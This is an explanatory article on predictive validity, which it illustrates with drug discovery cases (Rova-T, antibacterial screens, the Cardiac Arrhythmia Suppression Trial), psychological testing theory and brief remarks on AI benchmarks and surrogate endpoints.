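# Predictive validity: when constructed tests predict real-world outcomes

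## Tests, real outcomes and the link between them

Predictive validity is how well a test's results predict what later happens outside the test. Psychologists developed the idea for job selection and schooling, where employers and teachers want to know how someone will do later. Researchers now also apply it to drug experiments in animals, laboratory games that stand in for economic behaviour, and tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In these fields the real setting is often too slow, costly or dangerous to experiment in, so people build an artificial one and act on what they find there.

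One example is rovalpituzumab tesirine (Rova-T), a drug for small cell lung cancer. It combines an antibody that attaches to DLL3, a protein on the surface of most small cell tumours, with a poison that damages the cell's DNA. Its developers tested it on patient-derived xenografts, which are pieces of patients' tumours growing in mice whose immune systems are too weak to reject them. The tumours shrank and the effect lasted, according to the 2026 review *Decoding Small Cell Lung Cancer*. *Efficacy and Safety of Rovalpituzumab Tesirine Compared With Topotecan as Second-Line Therapy* (Blackhall, Jao and colleagues, 2021) then reported a trial in 444 patients with the same cancer and high levels of DLL3. The trial randomly assigned 296 to Rova-T and 148 to topotecan, the standard chemotherapy at that stage of the disease. Median survival was 6.3 months with Rova-T and 8.6 months with topotecan.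 An independent committee recommended ending recruitment because patients on Rova-T were dying sooner.

The mouse experiment is a *constructed test*, an artificial procedure whose result people use to forecast behaviour in a real setting. The *candidate* is the thing the test scores, here Rova-T. The *criterion* is the real-world outcome the test is meant to predict, here patient survival. Predictive validity is a property of the test, not the drug, and measuring it takes many candidates. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), define it as how closely the ranking of candidates on the test would match their ranking by usefulness in people. One failed drug therefore cannot show that xenografts predict badly, because even a test that is right about nineteen drugs in twenty is wrong about the other one.

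The same terms apply to AI. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in response to requests. An AI agent is a language model that has access to software tools and works through a task in many steps. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For a benchmark, the candidates are the models, and the criterion is how they perform in deployment, with real users or on real work.

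### Predictive validity and its neighbours

Much of the terminology dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before it is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, explained the four kinds of validity the committee had distinguished.

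To study *predictive validity*, an investigator gives people a test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome the test is meant to predict (the criterion) for the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer has workers manipulate blocks. The score may predict something that matters on the job, even though the employer has no interest in blocks.

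*Concurrent validity* is calculated in the same way, but both measurements are taken at about the same time. It is the natural choice when one test is meant to replace another, such as when a school wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. Such a study is far quicker because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts anything later. If a new benchmark ranks AI models exactly as an old one does, both rankings may still be wrong for real work.

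A test has *content validity* if its items are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, as when a firm's typing test uses text from its own correspondence. A typing test made of random strings of characters lacks content validity but might still predict typing speed.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property that people say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. To use the test to predict sweating, a researcher needs only that correlation and a description of the study. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. For example, the researcher could check whether high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and whether scores are unrelated to career aims.

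Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validity matters for prediction because people who use tests constantly face situations for which nobody has measured a correlation. A counsellor who must predict how a client will cope with an unfamiliar strain, for example, has to rely on some general idea of what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl were replying to the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who had written that a claim for a test beyond its specific criterion was "pure speculation". Their reply is persuasive wherever the things being tested change faster than outcomes arrive. A correlation measured on last decade's drugs applies to this decade's only if there is reason to think that the test works the same way for both.

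They also warned that the criterion can be worse than the test. Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale first earned trust because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. By 1955, if a child scored high but his teachers thought him stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' view. A mismatch between test and criterion counts against the test only to the extent that the criterion is sound, and a supervisor's rating of an employee is much easier to dispute than whether someone survived.

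Later writers, notably the psychologist Samuel Messick, broadened the idea of validity to include how people interpret and use scores, and the consequences of doing so. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI. It treats validity as dependent on the claim that someone draws from a score, while noting that this view is not universal. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Anyone can check the textbook claim against a criterion, whereas the claim about reasoning concerns a construct.

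Predictive validity is often confused with *reliability*, which means that the same candidate should get about the same score if tested again. This can be hard to achieve. Scannell and colleagues note that when some laboratory assays are repeated, the new results correlate with the earlier ones at less than 0.7. Scores that are mostly noise cannot predict much, but high reliability does not guarantee good predictions, because a test can return the same irrelevant number every time.

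*External validity* is the extent to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the original study. If every cancer drug shrank tumours four times as much in mice as in people, a drug that shrank them by 60% in mice would shrink them by only 15% in patients, so the 60% finding would have poor external validity. But the mouse test would still rank all the drugs correctly, and its predictive validity, measured as a correlation across drugs, would be perfect.

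Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Scannell and colleagues point to five different definitions of construct validity in research on psychiatric drugs alone.

### Where a test and reality can differ

A forecast can fail because the test and the real situation differ in the thing tested, the conditions or the outcome measured. Scannell and colleagues use a similar scheme for drug experiments, but they group conditions and outcomes together and add a heading for sloppy execution, such as using too few animals or letting assessors know which animals got the drug.

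A xenograft test uses human tissue, but very little of it. By one estimate, the graft put into a mouse measures two to three cubic millimetres, while even a small, operable tumour in a person is about a thousand times larger. A fragment that small is unlikely to contain the tumour's full genetic variety, and this variety tends to make advanced cancer resistant to treatment.

Conditions probably mattered more for Rova-T. A 2019 review of its target, *DLL3*, contrasts the drug's strong effect in mice with its poor tolerability in patients and suggests that the poison it carries may be the cause. The trial results are consistent with this. Blackhall and colleagues found fluid around the lungs in 29% of patients on Rova-T, compared with 4% on topotecan, and they note that toxic effects in an earlier study had ruled out higher doses or longer treatment. Of the patients who received Rova-T, 39%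 had only one dose. *Decoding Small Cell Lung Cancer* titles its account of the episode "A Validated Target, a Failed Drug". On this view, the mice had the right tumour and the right protein, but they were a poor guide to how much of the drug patients could tolerate. This is the most likely explanation, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

The outcome measured differs too. Experiments in cancer models typically track tumour growth over some weeks, whereas patients care about how long and how well they live. Even in human trials, slowing a cancer may not extend life. In a second large trial, which Blackhall and colleagues summarise, patients on Rova-T went longer than patients on placebo before their cancer progressed, but they did not live longer, according to an interim analysis. Time to progression served as a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome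 that matters.

A job-selection exercise tests the person who would do the job, but under different conditions, because the exercise lasts an hour and the applicant knows that assessors are watching. With an AI model, even the thing tested may change if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools after the test.

A good test need not look like reality. Developing drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus was impractical until researchers learned to make the virus's genetic material copy itself in cultured cells. A dish of cells resembles a patient far less than a mouse does, but it reproduced the one process that the drugs had to stop. A difference between the test and reality matters only if it changes the result for the candidates being tested. Scannell and colleagues call the range within which a test predicts its *domain of validity*, and they complain that drug researchers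 seldom state it.

### Three kinds of forecast

People use tests to find out which candidate is better, how large an effect or how frequent a failure will be, or whether something can happen at all. A test may succeed at one of these and fail at another, and Rova-T is a fairly clear example.

The xenografts correctly indicated that Rova-T could shrink small cell tumours in patients. Among the 287 trial patients on Rova-T with measurable disease, Blackhall and colleagues counted 42 (15%) whose tumours responded, one of them completely. But the typical response lasted only three and a half months, so the lasting regressions in mice greatly overstated how well the drug would work. It would also have been wrong to rank Rova-T above topotecan, the existing treatment, based on the xenografts, since 21% of patients responded to topotecan and their responses lasted longer.

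The three kinds of forecast have different requirements. To rank candidates, a test only needs to put them in the same order as the real setting would, so it can exaggerate every effect as long as it exaggerates them all to the same degree. To forecast a size or a rate, researchers also need to know how the test's scale converts to the real one. To forecast that something can happen, they need one clear case and a reason to think that the artificial conditions did not create it.

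In that last kind of forecast, a failure on the test establishes more than a clean record does. Suppose researchers run a safety test that counts how often a language model gives harmful answers to medical questions. One harmful answer establishes that the model can give one. But if 100 independent questions produce no harmful answers, the true rate for questions of that kind could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Real users may also ask other kinds of questions, and then the test rate, whether high or low, doesn't estimate the rate in deployment.

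### Correlation, base rate and positive predictive value

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a *correlation coefficient*, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, outcomes rise with test scores in a perfect straight line. At 0, scores don't help in a straight-line forecast, and below 0, high scorers tend to do worse. For values in between, imagine that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, and that someone picks two candidates at random and predicts that the one with the higher score will do better. If the correlation is 0.5, the prediction is right about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss. If it is 0.9, the prediction is right about six times in seven.

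Many decisions are yes or no, and other measures are more useful for these. *Sensitivity* is the share of good candidates that pass the test, and *specificity* is the share of bad candidates that fail it. After the test, a drug company or an employer needs to know what share of the candidates that passed are good, which neither measure gives. That share is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all tested candidates that are good.

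In a hypothetical example, 1,000 candidates take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Base rate | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. When good candidates are rare, as in early drug discovery, most of those that pass are bad, because there are so many bad ones that the test can wrongly pass. Likewise, when a test looks for something harmful and dangerous candidates are rare, most alarms are false.

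A stricter pass mark lets fewer bad candidates through but also rejects more good ones, so specificity rises and sensitivity falls. Scannell and colleagues point out that a test with acceptable predictive validity can still lead to wrong decisions if its users have set the pass mark wrongly without checking it. Checking is hard because drugs that fail the test almost never reach patients, so nobody finds out which of them would have worked.

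## What a small gain in predictive validity is worth

Drug companies can rarely measure how well a laboratory test predicts what happens in patients, but researchers can calculate how much a better test would help. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) found that when good drug candidates are rare, raising the correlation between test scores and real usefulness by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes a hundred times as many. Scannell and colleagues later put a financial value on the results.

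### The model

Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a search through a huge pool of candidates, such as chemical compounds, very few of which would work in patients. Each candidate has a true usefulness, which only trials in people can reveal, and a score on a test. The test's predictive validity, *r*, is the correlation between scores and usefulness across the pool. A company sets a pass mark, drops the candidates below it and spends more money on the rest.

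The more candidates the company can test, the stricter its pass mark can be. If only the top thousandth of compounds pass, it has to test about a thousand to get one, so cheaper testing allows a stricter mark.

The basic version of the model assumes that scores and usefulness follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, so an extra point of score adds the same expected usefulness anywhere on the scale. It also assumes that fewer than about one candidate in ten would work, which is realistic for early laboratory research but not for late clinical trials, where many of the remaining drugs are good. It reduces usefulness to one number, although a real drug has to be safe and practical to take as well as effective. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions, which often gave similar results but sometimes did not. The straight-line assumption matters most for the highest scores,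 because companies choose their candidates from that range. They usually have too few results from patients to check the assumption.

### Testing more or testing better

Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the highest score. Scores and usefulness are both in standard deviations above the average (about two-thirds of compounds lie within one standard deviation of the average). The highest score will average about 3.24. Under the model's assumptions, the chosen compound's expected usefulness is *r* times its score, or 1.62 when *r* = 0.5.

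| Compounds tested | Average top score | Usefulness of winner, *r* = 0.4 | Usefulness of winner, *r* = 0.5 | Usefulness of winner, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Improving the test to *r* = 0.6 raises the winner's expected usefulness to 1.94. With the old test, the company would have to test 10,000 compounds to get almost the same result (1.93). Extreme scores are so rare that testing ten times as many compounds raises the top score only slightly, whereas the winner's expected usefulness rises in direct proportion to *r*.

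The benefit depends on the starting point. For a company that tests 1,000 compounds, improving *r* from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth a thousandfold increase in testing, but improving from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth less than a fivefold increase.

Scannell and colleagues instead calculate how likely the winner is to be good enough to work in patients. They assume that one compound in 1,000 is good enough and that the company picks the best of 10,000. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the chance that the winner works, from 5% to 10%. With *r* still at 0.4, the company would need to test about 40 times as many compounds to reach 10%.

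The benefit is also large for a pass-fail test. With a base rate of 1%, the test in the earlier table (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) has a positive predictive value of only about 7.5%. Raising the specificity to 98% while keeping the same sensitivity cuts the number of bad candidates who pass by four-fifths and raises the positive predictive value to 29%.

This can also be calculated with odds. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the test's sensitivity (the share of good candidates who pass) divided by the share of bad candidates who pass. The odds start at 1 to 99. The first test multiplies them by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and the second by 40 (80% divided by 2%).

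In the bell-curve model, improving from 90% to 98% requires a large rise in *r*, from about 0.70 to 0.89. A smaller rise, from 0.7 to 0.8, with sensitivity still at 80%, would nearly double the share of good candidates among those that pass, from 7.5% to about 14%.

One good test works better than several mediocre tests run in a row. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test's pass mark is set at the top tenth of scores. A company using a single test that correlates 0.9 with usefulness screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. If it instead uses three tests that each correlate 0.6 with usefulness and with one another, it screens 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that pass are good.

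These calculations compare only benefits. A company can look up the price of testing ten times as many compounds, but nobody knows in general what it costs to raise *r* by 0.1. A company that tries may be unable to tell whether *r* has risen. Scannell and colleagues note that reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates with known outcomes.

They nevertheless estimate that, for a typical large drug company, a gain of 0.1 in predictive validity across all the work before human trials would be worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug it launches. This estimate depends on assumed costs and profits, so it is much less certain than the statistics. Scannell also has a commercial interest, since his consulting firm's clients include companies that sell such tests.

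### Did falling validity make drugs more expensive?

Scannell and Bosley developed their model to explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved greatly. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, falling about a hundredfold overall. Scannell and others named this trend "Eroom's Law", which is Moore's Law (the observation that computer chips improve exponentially) with "Moore" spelled backwards. One of the improvements in tools was in chemistry, where the number of compounds that a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

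Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened partly because good tests go out of use once they have led to good drugs. For example, researchers used laboratory models of stomach acid secretion to find safe and effective ulcer drugs. When the patents expired, the drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for more. Research moved towards diseases such as advanced cancers and Alzheimer's, for which the existing models had not led to many good drugs. Researchers kept using those models, sometimes for decades, because they had nothing better. The average validity of the tests in use could therefore fall even if no individual test got worse.

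They also suspect that companies sometimes switched to worse tests because those tests were faster and cheaper. Their main example, which Scannell and colleagues describe in detail, is the search for antibacterial drugs. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk, a researcher at the German company Bayer, tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932 he found a dye that protected mice but did not work on bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, which doctors used against streptococcal infections.

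By the mid-1990s, companies were instead testing large collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds in each. It found five promising leads, but no drug that worked against many kinds of bacteria and was worth trying in patients. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 such screens without finding a credible candidate.

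Scannell and colleagues point out that their model would predict this if *r* were 0.8 for Domagk's tests and 0.2 for the later screens. The same formula as before then gives the best of 200 compounds an expected usefulness of about 2.2, compared with about 1.1 for the best of ten million. But both values of *r* are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

There are good biological reasons to think the later screens were less predictive. A compound that sticks to an isolated protein may not be able to enter a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out. Bacteria may also need different genes in a dish than in a patient. Testing a compound in an infected mouse checks for both problems at once.

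Other explanations are possible. The later collections contained few compounds of the kind that make good antibiotics, and a broad-spectrum drug is harder to find than one for streptococcus. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had little chemistry to work with either, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests like his. But those companies may have made the easiest discoveries already. The comparison is also selective, because people are much more likely to remember a small screen that worked, as Domagk's did, than one that found nothing.

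For the industry as a whole, the evidence is weaker still. Scannell and Bosley present the retirement of good tests as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how the average validity of drug tests changed over the decades. A common alternative explanation is that researchers picked the "low-hanging fruit" first. Scannell and Bosley object that people who argue this seldom say what made the early drugs easy to find, and that it is circular to infer that they were easy to find from the low cost of finding them. The criticism is fair, but their own explanation is a version of the same idea, in which the easy diseases were the ones with good tests.

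It's also difficult to tell a disease with bad tests from one that no drug can treat. In a talk about his team's paper, Scannell gave the example of a lost limb. Researchers could reproduce the injury accurately in an animal, but nobody expects a drug to make the limb grow back. By contrast, drugs can help with depression, though animal models have been little use for finding new kinds of antidepressant. According to a 2025 article in Drug Target Review by Singh and Scannell, researchers discovered every major class by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Better tests could lead to many new drugs if the remaining diseases are mostly like depression, but if they are more like a lost limb, better tests would mainly save money by showing sooner that the candidates don't work.

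Predictive validity is only part of Scannell's explanation. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he tells Lubroth that four causes he proposed in 2012 are still "broadly correct". The first three are that new drugs have to compete with cheap older ones, society tolerates less risk, and companies got into the habit of spending more. The fourth, the only one directly about predictive validity, is that researchers overestimated what molecular methods and mass screening could do.

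A simple calculation also suggests that failures in human trials cannot fully explain the rise in cost per successful drug. Scannell says in the interview that about 90% of projects fail in people. Even if every drug that entered trials in 1950 had succeeded, a fall to a 10% success rate would raise the cost per successful drug only tenfold, and the actual increase was about a hundredfold. The rest must come from higher spending per candidate. Poor tests may have raised that spending by making companies search longer, but larger trials and stricter rules would also have raised it.

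The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, from a starting range of 20 to 30, according to Scannell in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. He thinks better tests are part of the reason, because genetic methods let researchers match a laboratory model to patients who have the same fault. This fits the theory, but many of the new drugs treat rare diseases and can each help fewer people, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery. Spending has also risen, and Scannell tells Lubroth that approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010.

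The model shows that a fall in validity could have cancelled out large gains in speed, and the antibacterial screens are a plausible case of this. How much of the industry's decline this explains is still conjecture. The same concern applies to newer search methods. Singh and Scannell argue that some early AI-based drug companies chose tests that suited machine learning but resembled human disease poorly, so they produced false positives faster.

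### What happens when people optimise for the test

Even when a company uses a test only to choose among candidates, the winner will usually be worse than its score suggests. In the first example, the best of 1,000 compounds had a score of 3.24 but an expected usefulness in patients of only 1.62. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because candidates come top partly because they are good and partly because something else raised their scores. The company was still right to pick the top scorer, since no other compound had a higher expected usefulness.

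Repeating the test helps only if the extra points came from random error, in which case the second score will probably be lower. Scannell and Bosley also consider a part of the score that is specific to the test. For instance, a compound might score well because it binds tightly to an isolated protein, even if this makes no difference in a patient. The compound will then get the same high score each time the test is repeated.

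The problem becomes worse when people change candidates to improve their scores. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target. Suppose that a compound's score is the sum of its real usefulness and a test-specific part, and that it starts with 2 points of each, for a total of 4. In each round, chemists can make one of two changes:

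- Change A adds 0.2 to usefulness, so the score rises by 0.2.
- Change B adds 1 to the test-specific part but takes 0.4 off usefulness, so the score rises by 0.6.

Chemists who see only the score will choose B every time. After five rounds, this raises the score from 4 to 7 but lowers usefulness from 2 to 0. Choosing A every time would have raised the score only to 5, but it would have raised usefulness to 3.

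Optimisation can also lower *r* itself. If usefulness and the test-specific part are independent and have equal standard deviations across compounds, the score correlates 0.71 with usefulness. If chemists then produce compounds in which the test-specific part has three times the standard deviation of usefulness, the correlation falls to 0.32. A value of *r* measured before optimisation may therefore be much too high afterwards.

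Something like this seems to have happened in the early years of target-based drug discovery, when companies looked first for compounds that acted on a particular protein. Scannell tells Lubroth that chemists first optimised for potency against the protein and ended up with compounds that were very poor in other ways. By the time the chemists tried these compounds in more realistic tests, it was too late to fix the problems.

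He contrasts this with the development of a class of stomach acid drugs in the early 1970s. As he recalls it, the chemists optimised the drugs partly in living animals, where they could measure acid production, the drug's behaviour in the body and its side effects at the same time. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but the chemists could see immediately when a change improved one property at the expense of another. His account is based on his memory of conversations with one of the chemists, not on a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is the same as in the numerical example.

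Another safeguard is a second test with different weaknesses. In the example where *r* was 0.71, averaging the scores of two equally good tests raises it to 0.82 if their test-specific parts are unrelated, but the second test adds nothing if those parts are identical. Scannell and Bosley find that a second test can even reduce the share of good candidates among those that pass, if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with real usefulness. When the tests have different weaknesses, fewer candidates do well on both, so the company has to screen more candidates. Chemists who optimise for the average of the two scores can also exploit the weaknesses of both tests, so it is safer to keep one test back for a final check.

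## How a test is validated against real outcomes

Scannell and Bosley could assume a value for a test's predictive validity when they calculated what a better test is worth. Measuring it requires candidates that have both a test score and a real outcome, and these are scarce. Researchers can match old test results with recorded outcomes, run the test on candidates known to have succeeded or failed, record forecasts and wait for the outcomes, or run trials that measure a quick substitute and the real outcome in the same people. The later methods in this list tend to give stronger evidence, but they also tend to take longer and cost more.

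### Matching old results with known outcomes

If a company has mouse results for every cancer drug it took into human trials, a researcher could look up how each drug did in patients and calculate the correlation between the mouse and human results within a few months. Scannell and colleagues suggest starting from a 2018 review by Shih and colleagues, which covered about 10,000 drugs, 2,400 mechanisms of action and 1,400 diseases. Every drug succeeded for some combinations of mechanism and disease, such as proton pump inhibitors for duodenal ulcers, while every drug failed for others, such as NMDA receptor antagonists for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. Researchers might learn what the good tests had in common by going back to the laboratory tests used for each group.

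Hindsight can bias this kind of validation. An old drug may have been tested in a dozen mouse experiments at different doses, and a researcher who knows the drug worked can easily find a reason to prefer the experiment in which the tumours shrank. Scannell and colleagues recommend working out the rules on one part of the archive and checking them on a matched part that nobody has looked at. This does not help if the whole archive is biased, for instance because laboratories published their successes and not their failures.

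Many records also stop before the real outcome is known. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug companies judge nearly every early test by the next step in development, because the real outcome is years away. A screen on isolated proteins might agree closely with the animal study that follows it but have almost no correlation with whether the drug helps patients, and the company wouldn't discover this until the human trials.

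The largest gap in the records is the candidates that failed the test and never reached patients. The correlation among the remaining candidates is usually too low, for the same reason that height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. This is range restriction, and statisticians have a standard correction for it:

corrected correlation = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

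Here *r* is the correlation among the candidates that passed, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those that passed. If scores follow a bell curve and a company drops the lowest 37% of them, *u* is about 1.5. An observed correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.375 / √1.078, or 0.36.

The effect is much larger in early drug discovery. If only the top 1% of candidates pass, *u* is about 3.2. A test that correlates 0.50 with usefulness across all candidates will then correlate only about 0.18 among those that passed, so a company that looks only at those candidates could easily discard a good test.

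The formula assumes that the company selected drug candidates by their test scores alone, and that the linear relationship between score and outcome among the candidates it kept also holds for those it dropped. The first assumption is rarely quite true, because companies also drop drugs over cost, patents or a competitor's head start. Specialists in job testing still dispute how large a correction is justified.

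Another correction adjusts for noise in the criterion, the outcome the test is meant to predict. If the criterion is a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only 0.60, even a perfect test could not predict the ratings perfectly. Dividing the test's observed correlation with the ratings by the square root of their reliability, here 0.60, estimates how well the test would predict a perfectly measured outcome. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25 / √0.60, or 0.32. Death is recorded with so little error that it needs almost no correction. Correcting for noise in the test as well would be a mistake when deciding whether to use it, because the user will have to act on the noisy scores.

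Together, the two corrections raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.46, if 0.60 is the reliability among the candidates that passed. Nearly half of the corrected figure comes from assumptions, so careful researchers also report the uncorrected correlation.

Neither correction makes up for a small sample. With 39 candidates, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.64, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. With about 275 candidates, the interval would narrow to between 0.30 and 0.49. Correcting for range restriction also widens the interval. If the 39 candidates all came from the top 1% of scores and their correlation was 0.18, the correction would raise the estimate to about 0.50, but the interval would go from between −0.14 and 0.47 to between −0.42 and 0.86, which is too wide to show whether the test predicts the outcome.

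### Testing known successes and failures

Researchers can fill the gap left by rejected candidates by choosing a set of drugs whose good and bad effects in people are already known and testing them all. Scannell and colleagues call this *pharmacological calibration*, and they know of examples with toxicity tests and cancer cell lines. It also helps a company set the pass mark by showing which score best separates the drugs that worked from those that didn't.

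The choice of drugs used to validate a test matters a great deal. Scannell and colleagues describe an industry consortium's standards for laboratory models of the human liver, which include a list of drugs known to injure the liver and less toxic drugs from the same classes. Drug companies need to tell such similar drugs apart, which is hard. Showing that a model can tell a notorious poison from a harmless vitamin would prove little because the task is easy. Researchers also need to agree on a definition of "known toxicity", since several are in use.

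A set that contains mostly extreme cases makes a test look better than it is. This is the reverse of range restriction, and the same formula applies, except that *u* is now how many times as widely outcomes vary in the set as among ordinary candidates. If they vary twice as widely, a test that correlates 0.40 with usefulness among ordinary candidates will correlate about 0.66 in the set.

The researcher also chooses the share of good drugs in the set. A set of half successes and half failures would give a positive predictive value far too high for early discovery, where perhaps one candidate in a hundred is good. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better to new candidates, provided that the drugs in the set are about as hard to classify.

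The result can also be inflated because a test's developers usually know the famous drugs in their field and may have adjusted the test until it gave the right results for them. The next candidate may work differently from all of those drugs, so a reference set mainly shows whether the test could have found drugs that are already known.

### Recording forecasts before the outcome

Hindsight cannot influence a forecast recorded before the outcome. For the forecast to be useful, researchers need to fix the version of the test, the list of candidates, the outcome they will count and the date they will count it. The wait may be ten years for a drug, but only weeks or months after release for an AI model. Scannell and colleagues recommend that companies start recording their opinions of each test now and return to them as projects succeed or fail.

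Recording a forecast doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes for rejected candidates. The forecast can also help make itself come true, since a company that believes in a drug may give it a larger trial and better-chosen patients. Hiding the scores from the people who run the trial prevents this. Advancing a few low scorers at random would supply the missing outcomes, but it is expensive and, in medicine, often unethical.

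Researchers can use frozen forecasts to check *calibration*, for example whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A correlation does not measure calibration, so researchers often use the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better.

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 drugs succeed. A test picks out 20 of the 100 as promising, and 8 of those succeed. The other 2 successes are among the 80 drugs the test did not pick.

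| Forecasts | Chance given to the 20 | Chance given to the 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 80% | 5% | 0.100 |
| Base rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Recalibrated | 40% | 2.5% | 0.068 |

The test is informative, since promising drugs succeed sixteen times as often as the others. But the overconfident forecasts are worse than ignoring the test and giving every drug a 10% chance. Replacing 80% with 40%, the rate at which promising drugs succeeded, makes the test useful again. The new percentages come from the same 100 drugs, so they would need to be checked on other drugs.

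Accuracy is especially misleading without a baseline. If the test's users predict success for the 20 promising drugs and failure for the rest, they get 86 of 100 drugs right, but they would get 90 right by predicting failure every time. A new test should also improve on the information people already have. Scannell and colleagues note that drug projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetics supports the choice of target, so a mouse experiment is worth paying for only if it improves on predictions based on that genetic evidence.

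### Measuring the substitute and the real outcome in one trial

The best evidence comes from randomised trials that measure both a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters. These trials assign treatment at random, so they show its effect on both.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic example. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives too. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients with few or no symptoms. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 (75%) whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The drugs had therefore already passed the surrogate test in every patient compared.

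Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, reports that this trial also ended early because more patients on the drug were dying, even though it suppressed the extra beats.

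Extra heartbeats predicted death, but they were a bad surrogate for it. They were probably in part a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs could also cause dangerous rhythms. A correlation between patients cannot rule out either problem, because the patients differ in many other ways and the correlation does not show what happens when a treatment changes the surrogate.

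The same mistake is easy to make with cancer drugs. Patients whose tumours shrink often live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but they may also have been healthier or had milder disease to begin with. Guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on whether the health service should pay for treatments, warns that an association across patients is not enough (reproduced in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). NICE's own appraisals often have less than that. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 37 proposed surrogates in selected NICE cancer appraisals and found an explicit measure of association for only six. For one of the six, the appraisal cited evidence that patients with no detectable cancer after treatment had about half the death rate of other patients, which is again an association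 across patients.

#### The Prentice criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the real outcome, and the reverse should also hold. A trial of the surrogate could then replace a trial of the outcome as a test of whether the treatment works. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives the four conditions that researchers check in practice:

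- The treatment improves the real outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
- After the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect on the real outcome.

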